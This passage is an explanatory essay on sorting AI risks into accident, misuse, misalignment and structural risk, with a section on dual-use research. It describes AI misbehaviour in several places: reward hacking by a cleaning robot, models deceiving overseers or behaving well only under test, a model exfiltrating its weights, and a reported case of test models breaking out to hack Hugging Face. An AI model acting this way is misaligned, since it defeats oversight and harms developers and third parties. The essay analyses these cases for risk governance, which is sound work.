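# Accident and misuse as ways of classifying AI risk, and the dual-use problem for AI researchers

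## What accident, misuse and dual use mean

Researchers and policymakers most often sort the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Dual use, a term AI researchers borrowed from older fields, means that knowledge or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It creates a practical problem for researchers because they cannot control who uses a method once they publish it. They therefore have to decide beforehand what to study, what to release and whom to work for.

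Ammonium nitrate illustrates all three terms. It is dual use because farmers use it as fertilizer and bomb-makers use it in explosives. It is an accident if a badly kept store of it blows up, and misuse if somebody builds a bomb from it.

The same distinctions apply to AI. The typical accident in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. The paper's examples of misuse include deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic images, video or audio that a fraudster might use to trick people into giving up money or passwords. As an example of dual use, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) cites software that examines other programs for security holes, which defenders can patch and attackers can exploit.

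The word "accident" can mislead because it suggests a breakdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies "accidental" to any unintended harm, and notes that a system can carry out its assigned task well and still produce the result its designers wanted to avoid. "Misuse" is less clearly defined. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it to any unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case, and Brundage and colleagues use "unintentional misuse" for things like algorithmic bias. Under the definitions above, bias that nobody wanted is an accident, and misuse requires a person who means to do harm.

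### Where the pair came from

Before 2016, much of the public argument about AI risk concerned superintelligent machines that did not exist. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to treat AI risk as an engineering problem. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative and called for work that starts from real machine learning research. The paper defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example.

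The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase to clean faster, because nothing in its objective mentions vases. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

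Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor. Getting good behaviour from infrequent checks is called scalable oversight. Even with a correct objective, learning can cause harm. A robot that experiments with mopping might push a wet mop into an electrical socket, which would be a failure of safe exploration. A robot trained in factories might use harsh factory cleaners in an office because of distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions in which the system is used.

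"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes lines of research for each problem, not finished remedies. Even keeping the robot from breaking the vase is hard, because no designer can list every breakable thing in advance. The designer might instead subtract from the robot's reward a penalty for changing the environment at all. In the simplest version, the penalty is the distance, $d(s_i, s_0)$, between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its state at the start, $s_0$. But such a robot would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the outcome of the robot's actions with the outcome had it stayed passive, but passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can do harm.

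Another proposal penalises influence, so that the robot keeps its bucket of water out of a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a measure of influence called empowerment, but explains why it would not quite work. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens next. It doesn't measure the size of the agent's effects, so an agent with one button that cuts the power to a million houses has only one bit of empowerment. Penalising empowerment might also lead an agent to smash a vase to rid itself of the option of smashing it later.

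The paper treats changed conditions more mathematically. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of data in training and $p^*$ the distribution in use. If the mix of inputs $x$ changes but the relation between an input and its correct output $y$ does not, then $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$. A developer can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ to estimate how well the system will do in the new setting. The paper warns that this assumption can't be tested, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. It also warns that the estimate becomes very unstable unless the two distributions are close. It suggests training on many distributions at once, and building systems that recognise unfamiliar conditions and then ask a human or act cautiously.

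All of this is work for whoever builds the system, and none of it would stop a person who wanted the vase broken. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls that problem "abuse" and lists it among urgent topics outside the paper's scope, along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy. A footnote explains that security concerns attacks *on* a legitimate AI system, as when a criminal fools a face-recognition system, while abuse concerns attacks *with* one, as when a criminal trains a system to break into websites.

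Brundage and colleagues addressed misuse two years later. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the accident paper. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and they counted both attacks with AI and attacks on it. Like the accident paper, their report uses a cleaning robot as an example. In an invented scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a robot of the same make as those that clean a government ministry. It follows the ministry's own robots into the building, collects litter and sweeps corridors, and then, when its camera detects the finance minister, drives up to her and explodes. The robot did what the assassin wanted, so a better-designed objective would not have prevented the attack.

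The report's argument for expecting more such harm rests largely on the cost of attacks. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personal message to one victim, works better than mass spam but takes skilled labour, because somebody has to pick the target, study their friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. Software that does part of this work lets more people attempt the fraud, more often and against more victims. The report applies similar reasoning to physical attacks and to political uses such as automated propaganda and surveillance. Much of its support comes from early research demonstrations and imagined scenarios, which are better evidence of what attackers could do than of how often they would do it.

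The 2018 report deliberately excludes accidents, which it leaves to the AI safety literature. It also excludes indirect effects such as mass unemployment, dangers that arise from interactions between actors who mean no harm, and any technology not plausible within about five years.

Because the problem was now a person with bad intentions, the remedies moved away from the design of the system. Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

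- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing malicious use.
- Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with longer experience of dual use, above all computer security. Their main example is red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find the weak points.
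- The discussion should take in more kinds of people, from ethicists to national security experts and the general public.

They also raised, without settling, the question of whether some AI results need a risk assessment before publication.

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division into misuse and accident as a prevailing approach in the field. They observed that the label people choose affects which remedies they consider. Those who see misuse think about a malicious person's motives and access to the technology, while those who see an accident think about an engineer's competence and caution. The accident paper remains a reference point, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the earlier paper's five problems with real-world cases to look for what the definitions miss. Two kinds of risk do not fit well into either category. Misalignment is an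 AI system knowingly acting against what its developer intended. Structural risk is harm produced by incentives and competition among many actors, which changing one actor's behaviour would not have prevented.

### Two older meanings of dual use

EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, with both civil and military purposes. The regulation lists controlled items, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, sensors and lasers. Anyone who wants to send a listed item out of the EU needs an authorisation and must tell the authorities what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Unlisted items also need an authorisation if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A researcher who emails a controlled file abroad counts as an exporter.

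This scheme does not treat all military use as harmful, and the authorities mainly want to know who will end up with the item. The regulation extends beyond military use to surveillance technology that a government is likely to use against its own people.

In the life sciences, the contrast is between benefit and harm, and the controls apply to research. Almost any advance in biology could help somebody do damage, so American officials added "of concern" to "dual use research" to mark out the research that worried them. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, gives the 2012 definition as life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or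 national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition a good deal, and the 2012 policy and its 2014 companion narrowed it further, to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

The United States has since dropped the short list. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited set of pathogens to a test of potential consequences. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The term covers work with a biological agent if the work could have significant negative consequences for society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

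In its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), the World Health Organization still uses the older term "dual-use research" for work that could do both good and harm. It acknowledges that there is no international standard for weighing the risks of such work against its benefits, and that many researchers may not recognise when their own work qualifies.

### Why general-purpose AI fits neither meaning well

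A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, will translate a letter, write a computer program or explain a chemical reaction for anyone who asks. Export control depends on someone being able to state the end use and the end user. The seller of an industrial laser can usually state both, but the developer of a model with thousands of uses cannot, because users choose the purpose with each request. Brundage and colleagues made the point broadly, writing that AI is dual-use in the same way that human intelligence is.

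Easy copying makes the dual-use problem worse. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a second copy costs almost nothing, whereas a second laser costs about as much as the first. Brundage and colleagues observed that attackers may struggle to afford powerful computers but can get software and scientific findings much more easily, and that other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Hardware is still a constraint, because large models need expensive chips to run. Chips are physical goods with a buyer and a destination, so export control suits them much better than it suits models.

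The life-sciences meaning fails for a different reason. A review board can look at one experiment on one virus and ask whether somebody could directly misapply the result. Research that makes a general model better at reasoning has no particular application. Brundage and colleagues thought foundational AI research was inherently dual-use, and if that is right, a test for harmful potential will cover either all of it or none. The test works better on narrow projects, such as a tool that writes working attacks on software, which is about as easy to judge as a virus experiment.

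The 2026 American policy faces this difficulty when AI is used in biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of novel biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. For AI in biology more generally, it commits the government only to having a group monitor developments.

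### The choices a researcher controls

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example to write longer programs without error. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, and includes work on the five accident problems. Both definitions are based on a project's aim, but one project can have both effects. Amodei and colleagues suggested building a speech recogniser that can detect when its output is likely to be wrong, and remarked that it would also have obvious practical value.

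Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people in both kinds of research, so knowing where someone works is not enough to tell what their job contributes.

Researchers first choose what to study, and Brundage and colleagues asked them to consider a project's potential applications before starting it. Much depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a piece of knowledge helps those who cause harm more than those who prevent it.

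A developer may release a model with open weights, which means publishing its learned parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can take the release back. Restricted access lets only vetted people use a model or finding, under conditions the holder sets. A researcher can also publish a description and keep the working system private, or publish nothing.

Researchers also choose whom to work for. The important consideration is the counterfactual effect of taking a job, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. This effect depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if the researcher declined it. Refusing a job changes little if an equally able colleague soon takes it, but may change a good deal if the company can find nobody else.

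## How to sort an AI risk by who intended the harm, and where the sorting fails

Anyone who wants to sort an AI risk by intent can ask four questions about it, in this order:

1. Did the user intend the harm? If so, it is misuse.
2. If not, did the AI system knowingly act against what its developer intended? That is misalignment.
3. If not, did the harm take everyone by surprise, including the system? That is an ordinary accident, which some safety researchers call a mistake.
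4. Would the harm have happened even if any one of the people, companies or systems involved had acted differently? That is a structural risk.

The first three questions are about what a person or system wanted or knew. The fourth is about what would have happened otherwise, so its answer can be yes even when an earlier question has already produced a label. For example, a company might release a faulty system by mistake because it was hurrying to beat rivals who would have made the same mistake a month later. The fourth question is therefore worth asking every time.

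Misalignment also overlaps with accident. Neither the developer nor the user intends the harm a misaligned system causes, so the harm counts as an accident in the broad sense. Safety researchers treat misalignment separately because testing is the usual defence against ordinary accidents, and a system that works against its developer may behave well during tests.

People often foresee a harm, don't want it, and go ahead anyway. None of the first three questions covers this case, and much of the argument about the scheme is about it.

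### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version of this scheme. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, and they name four areas of risk:

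- Misuse: the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly goes against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that survive checking by human overseers but that it knows are wrong.
- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it will.
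- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and meets the test in the fourth question.

They chose these areas because each needs a different kind of defence. A cyberattack, for example, may come from a criminal with access to a model or from a model acting on its own, and a developer would defend against the two differently. Sorting by subject, with one heading for cyberattacks and another for loss of control, could put both under the same heading.

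The developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the criminal's reach. It tests whether the model has such abilities, trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, limits risky functions to vetted customers and guards the model's weights against theft. Keeping outsiders away doesn't help against a misaligned model, which is already inside the company. The developer first tries to train the model not to pursue bad goals, which requires people to judge its work accurately even when it is more skilled than they are. In case that fails, the developer also limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee it can't trust.

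The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers a model that has learned a harmful bias as a kind of instinct, and a model whose training has led it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good and that its developer is wrong about this. The model doesn't have to hide anything. This breadth keeps misaligned systems from being excluded on a technicality, but it also makes misalignment hard to distinguish from a mistake in practice. If two models produced the same harmful output, one because it lacked a fact and the other because it disregarded that fact, an investigator could tell them apart only by establishing what each had learned.

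Shah and colleagues name four areas but work on only two. They set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They admit that such harm is unlikely partly because the bar for calling harm severe is so high. They still list four remedies for mistakes: making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that each action is safe before it takes effect, and introducing the system in stages.

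They set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They still expect some of their technical work to help. For example, if developers can train a model to follow any target they choose, a regulator can require models to follow a loosely worded rule.

These limits are reasonable for a plan about what one company's engineers should do, but they would be poor for a government, which can create institutions and has to care about harm much less severe than a catastrophe. The argument about mistakes also assumes that companies will carry out the ordinary safety engineering, and the history of self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt that.

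### How other schemes divide the same risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts AI risks into three classes. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of capable AI, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

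The second class therefore combines misalignment and mistakes. This helps a policymaker who wants to know whether a person or a machine went wrong, but it hides the fact that the two need different remedies, which was the distinction that mattered most to Shah and colleagues. More testing helps with faulty code, but it helps much less with a model that can tell when it is being tested. Such models had become more common, according to the report.

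"Systemic" also differs from "structural". The job losses that economists fear would be both, because one employer who declined to automate would make almost no difference to the labour market. Loneliness among some heavy users of AI companion apps is systemic in the report's sense, but a single company could reduce it among its own users by changing its app. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a lawyer and a safety researcher can easily misunderstand each other when they use the word.

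Even the malicious class includes cases where nobody intends harm. The section on manipulation covers propaganda and scams, but also the possibility that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, accidentally rewards the model for manipulating them. The experts seem to have put it there because the harm looks the same, although the remedy is to change the training, not to keep criminals out.

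In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 published frameworks. They recorded who or what caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's deployment, rather than giving it a single label. They found 1,480 of the descriptions clear enough to code this way.

The frameworks attributed 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions (another passage of the paper gives 37%). The remaining 21% arose from people and AI together or had no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35% of the risks, and the frameworks did not specify intent for the other 30% or so. The frameworks placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% fell in both periods or had no clear timing.

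These percentages count the risks that published frameworks list. They don't measure how likely or severe the harms are, and Slattery and colleagues warn that they have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the same risks the same way. But if about three in ten published descriptions of AI risk fall under "other" because they don't specify intent, a scheme that sorts by intent first will often lack the information it needs.

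The table matches the schemes as closely as they allow.

| Label | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse, if against the developer's intent | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | Malfunction: loss of control | Usually AI, intentional |
| Ordinary accident | Mistake | Malfunction: reliability | AI or human, unintentional |
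| Structural risk | Structural risk | Partly covered by systemic risk | No causal code; competition between developers appears in a separate list of harms |

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, is the newest of the large schemes and mostly does not use intent. It sorts risks by their impact into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structural effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. According to the report, the first three have already caused considerable harm, the fourth is building up slowly, and the fifth is still poorly understood. The report matches the response to the urgency and possible size of the harm, with quick containment for frequent harms and tests before deployment for irreversible ones.

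Sorting by impact helps an official decide which risks to deal with first, and it doesn't require knowing what a criminal or a model intended. It is less useful for deciding what to do about them. An AI-assisted weapon could go under the first heading because a criminal built it, or under the fifth because it might kill millions. A power cut belongs under critical systems whether it was caused by a hacker, a misaligned agent or a badly informed one, but engineers would still have to find out which before they could prevent another.

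### Four cases and the remedies they suggest

The hacker is the easiest case to sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an attack, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decision points. The attacker meant to do harm and the developer did not want it, so the case is misuse. The remedies are to detect and cut off the attacker, train the model to refuse, and use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. The amount of automation does not change the label, although the attacker's part will become harder to see as it shrinks.

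Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs an electricity grid and does not know that one transmission line needs maintenance. It sends too much power through the line, which burns out and causes a power cut. This is a mistake, and the obvious remedies are to give the agent the maintenance records, test it on a simulated grid, and have separate software block any action that would overload a line. If the agent had the records and overloaded the line anyway because that improved its score, the case would be misalignment. Better records would then not help, although the blocking software still would.

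The third case is a real one from early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recounted a year later that commentators first blamed the car's vision software, as one would expect with an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

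Nobody wanted the pedestrian to die, so the crash is an accident. But the usual remedy for such an accident, a better vision system, would not have helped on this account, because the existing one had worked well enough. The more promising remedies are a ban on road tests without working emergency brakes, and legal liability heavy enough to outweigh the wish to impress the boss. It is also hard to say that nobody saw the danger, because people who switch off an emergency brake know what it is for.

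The fourth case is the hardest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform millions of software developers use (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). The tests measured hacking capabilities, but nobody had asked the models to hack Hugging Face.

Within weeks, different people had classified the event differently. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) used the language of accidents and reported OpenAI's statement that the models had acted "inadvertently". ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described a system escaping its makers. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue,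 but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The remedy depends on the label. If the incident was a security issue, OpenAI should seal the test environment and Hugging Face should protect its passwords better. If it was an ordinary mistake, the models needed clearer information about which computers belonged to the test. If it was misalignment, that might not be enough, because the models may have learned to finish the task in any way that worked. OpenAI would then have to change how it trains them and watch them more closely.

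Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, rejected all of these labels because they shift attention from the managers to the models. Using OpenAI's disclosures and other records, they found that about nine weeks passed between the first warning signs in late May and the shutdown of the research models in late July. Staff saw several alerts in that time, and at one point applied partial fixes and resumed the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would call the incident a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They worry that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved will end up building the company's defence.

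Their timeline is good evidence that earlier human decisions could have prevented the break-in. Their more general claim, that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions, is less useful for preventing the next one. Staff can let tests run after an alarm and the model can also have learned a bad way of solving problems, so a company that fixed only its chain of command or only the model would leave the other problem in place. They do identify a real difficulty with the second question, though. They point out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work, and when a developer does that, it is harder to tell what the developer intended and whether the model knowingly went against it.

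The incident also fits awkwardly into the published lists of risks. It happened during testing, and the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues examined assign only 13% of risks to that period. In February, the International AI Safety Report had found no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack by itself in the real world.

### Looking past the last step

The Uber case led Zwetsloot and Dafoe to criticize the accident and misuse labels in general. They argue that both labels direct attention only to the last step in the chain of causes, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This limits the choice of remedies to ones aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, although earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm. They compare the problem to explaining an avalanche,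 where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In a crisis, even a government that only wanted to defend itself felt pressure to act before it knew what its neighbours were doing. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how a structural risk could work but is weak evidence of how often such risks occur.

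Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing that ability and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems, yet AI would have made it more likely. They don't claim to know how plausible this is.

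In the railway and nuclear examples, technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, whereas at Uber, competition changed how people built the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count both kinds of influence as structural, but the Uber crash does not clearly pass the strict test in the fourth question. If the engineers had left the brake on, the car would apparently have stopped, so changing one decision would have prevented the death.

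The example works better as a claim about risk than about one event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe situations in which the *level of risk* stays about the same after one actor changes. A more cautious engineer at Uber would have saved a life that night, but other engineers under the same pressure, there or at a competitor, might have taken a similar shortcut soon afterwards. So it helps to ask the fourth question twice, once about the event and once about events of that kind. The second answer is harder to establish because a single crash can't show what other companies would have done. The evidence would have to come from comparing companies under more and less pressure.

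Remedies for structural risks change everyone's incentives together. Within a country, legislatures, courts and agencies can do this through regulation and liability, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators often lack the money and skill. No comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. An official in that position may fully understand the danger of accidents and still build the weapons.

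People can also apply the structural label too broadly. Almost every harm has some incentive behind it, including the hacker's, so a loose definition would cover almost everything and wouldn't help anyone choose a remedy. The strict test is useful because it excludes some harms. If one company could have prevented the harm without losing too much, competition is a poor excuse and the harm doesn't count as structural.

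### Whether "accident" excuses people who knew the risk

In the blog post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) makes a different complaint about the two labels. He is writing about existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments step in, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. If disaster follows, he argues, calling it an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did.

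Krueger thinks "misuse" is no better, because it suggests that someone meant to cause the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He therefore thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change, which is a well-known effect of burning petrol but not the reason anyone burns it.

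Most of the replies were about the word "accident":

- John Wentworth associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had actually dealt with, which he took to be its normal meaning in engineering and industry.
- Rohin Shah, later the first-named author of the Google DeepMind paper, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and for which they blame Boeing. To him "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong.
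- Steven Byrnes could not see why calling something an accident would absolve anyone. He imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of a shop. He also pointed out that the presidential commission on the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame.
- Rob Bensinger thought the real trouble with the word was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

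Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, agreed with Krueger and reported that people who work in road safety are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Byrnes came to accept that people in different fields may understand the word differently, which seems right. A nuclear engineer can use "accident" without excusing anyone, but a company spokesman who uses it with a general audience may partly excuse the company, even if he doesn't mean to.

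Replacing the word "accident" is awkward. Evan Murphy suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophes from misaligned AI. Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was for someone else, and that people would start arguing about developers' states of mind instead of examining the AI. A few months later, the post *Proposal* instead urged people to describe the danger from unaligned AI as accident risk, so that listeners would stop assuming that the subject was misuse.

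An ambiguity underlies the quarrel over connotations, and a definition can fix it. Intending a harm can mean aiming at it, or just expecting it and carrying on. Krueger used the second meaning when he wrote in the discussion that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Slattery and colleagues did too, coding a risk as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. By their rule, a company that foresees some deaths from a product and sells it anyway has caused them intentionally. Under the definitions used here, those deaths are accidents, because nobody aimed at them. Either rule works if whoever applies the label separately records whether people knew of the danger. Seb Farquhar, another participant, suggested nearly the same thing when he placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse.

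### What is left once the words are settled

Byrnes asked how much of the argument was about words and how much was about what will actually go wrong. To find out, he proposed asking whether Krueger would still object if a program replaced every "accident" in a text with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AI did not specifically intend and desire.

Krueger would object to the longer phrase because it still implies one AI system and one group of people who switched it on, and so leaves out dangers that come from many developers at once. It also encourages people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when competition keeps pushing them to be less careful. Changing the wording won't settle this disagreement, because it is about causes.

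Byrnes was thinking mostly about a powerful system that does things its designers never wanted. He compared the knowledge of how to build such a system safely to a manual that people don't yet have and will eventually need, even if they delay building the system. Krueger considered the manual an incredibly ambitious goal, and thought it would be significantly easier for people to agree never to build such systems than to agree to wait until somebody can do it safely.

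The two views differ on how much a reliable safety method would help. If ignorance is the main danger, developers would adopt the method and most of the risk would go away. But if incentives are the main danger, some developers would skip it whenever it made their product slower or more expensive, and the careful ones would fall behind their competitors.

Neither man offered data, and the two real cases above help only a little. The Uber engineers switched off a working brake, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue despite working alarms. Both decisions fit Krueger's view. But OpenAI's own explanation was that its models had learned misaligned strategies, a technical problem that more careful managers could have contained but would not have known how to solve. The cases suggest that both kinds of cause contributed, but two cases can't show which matters more in general.

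Byrnes came to agree with Krueger that accident and misuse are a poor way to divide up existential risk. In his own example, two countries are at war, and the generals on each side ask a powerful AI to help them win, even if that means killing enemy soldiers and bystanders. Each AI does what its side asks, and together they kill everyone. Neither system malfunctioned, and Byrnes did not want to say that either side had necessarily misused its AI. The risk here is almost purely structural, although it would not be structural if a single general could have ended the war by standing down.

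Byrnes still wanted to distinguish between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted. He observed that newcomers tend to assume talk of AI killing everyone must be about a villain, even after he has explained many times that it isn't. Krueger doubted that the line was as firm as it looked, because people's intentions are always incomplete. The generals, for example, wanted victory but had not specified that anyone should survive.

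### Mixed cases, and harm the developer wants

Many cases belong under more than one label. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. In their example of overlap, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which involves both misalignment and misuse. They advise applying the remedies from both areas, so the company would restrict what the system can access and also guard against outside thieves.

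This advice resolves most of the difficulty, because a person who sorts by remedy does not have to choose one label. The ordered questions are more likely to mislead, because it is easy to stop at the first yes. Bensinger described someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI but fails to align it. The first question makes this misuse, because the person meant to do harm. Bensinger would call it an accident, because that person's wishes make no difference if they can't control the system, and the result looks like any other loss of control. In practice, one would want both to keep the system away from such a person and to make sure it was safe in anyone's hands.

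Each added remedy takes money and staff, however, and some remedies work against each other. For example, training a system to follow its user's wishes more faithfully also makes it more useful to a malicious user.

The scheme has a more serious gap when the developer wants the harm. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent. Suppose a government orders a system to track down its critics, a company that understands and accepts this purpose builds it, and the system works perfectly. By their definitions this isn't misuse, because the developer approved, and it isn't misalignment or a mistake, because the system did what its makers wanted. It isn't structural either, if the company could have stopped it by refusing. The same gap appears if the government builds the system itself.

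The gap is understandable in a developer's plan for its own products. Google DeepMind can restrict what its customers do, but a company's access controls don't protect against the people who run the company. Anyone applying the scheme more widely should drop the reference to the developer, so that misuse requires only a person who means to do harm. Slattery and colleagues would code the imaginary government's project as human and intentional, and their separate list of harms includes both malicious surveillance and the concentration of power. Remedies for harm that a developer intends would have to come from people the developer does not control, such as courts, legislators and foreign governments, or from employees who refuse to do the work.

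There is an argument for leaving such cases out. When Murphy suggested that "misuse" still suited people who do bad things with an obedient AI, Krueger agreed only in part. He wanted to concentrate on human extinction, because arguments over lesser wrongs easily become political and make it harder for people to cooperate. A government's critics and its police will disagree about whether tracking the critics is a harm at all. Weapons raise a similar difficulty, because they are meant to hurt people and the dispute is over whether the harm is justified. The World Internet Conference's study calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but does not cover them. A classification that leaves out police and armies will be easier to agree on, but it will omit some of the organisations best able to do deliberate harm with AI.

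## How to judge whether a result helps attackers more than defenders

When the main danger of a piece of research is misuse, publishing it would help some people who want to do harm, but also people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare the two effects.

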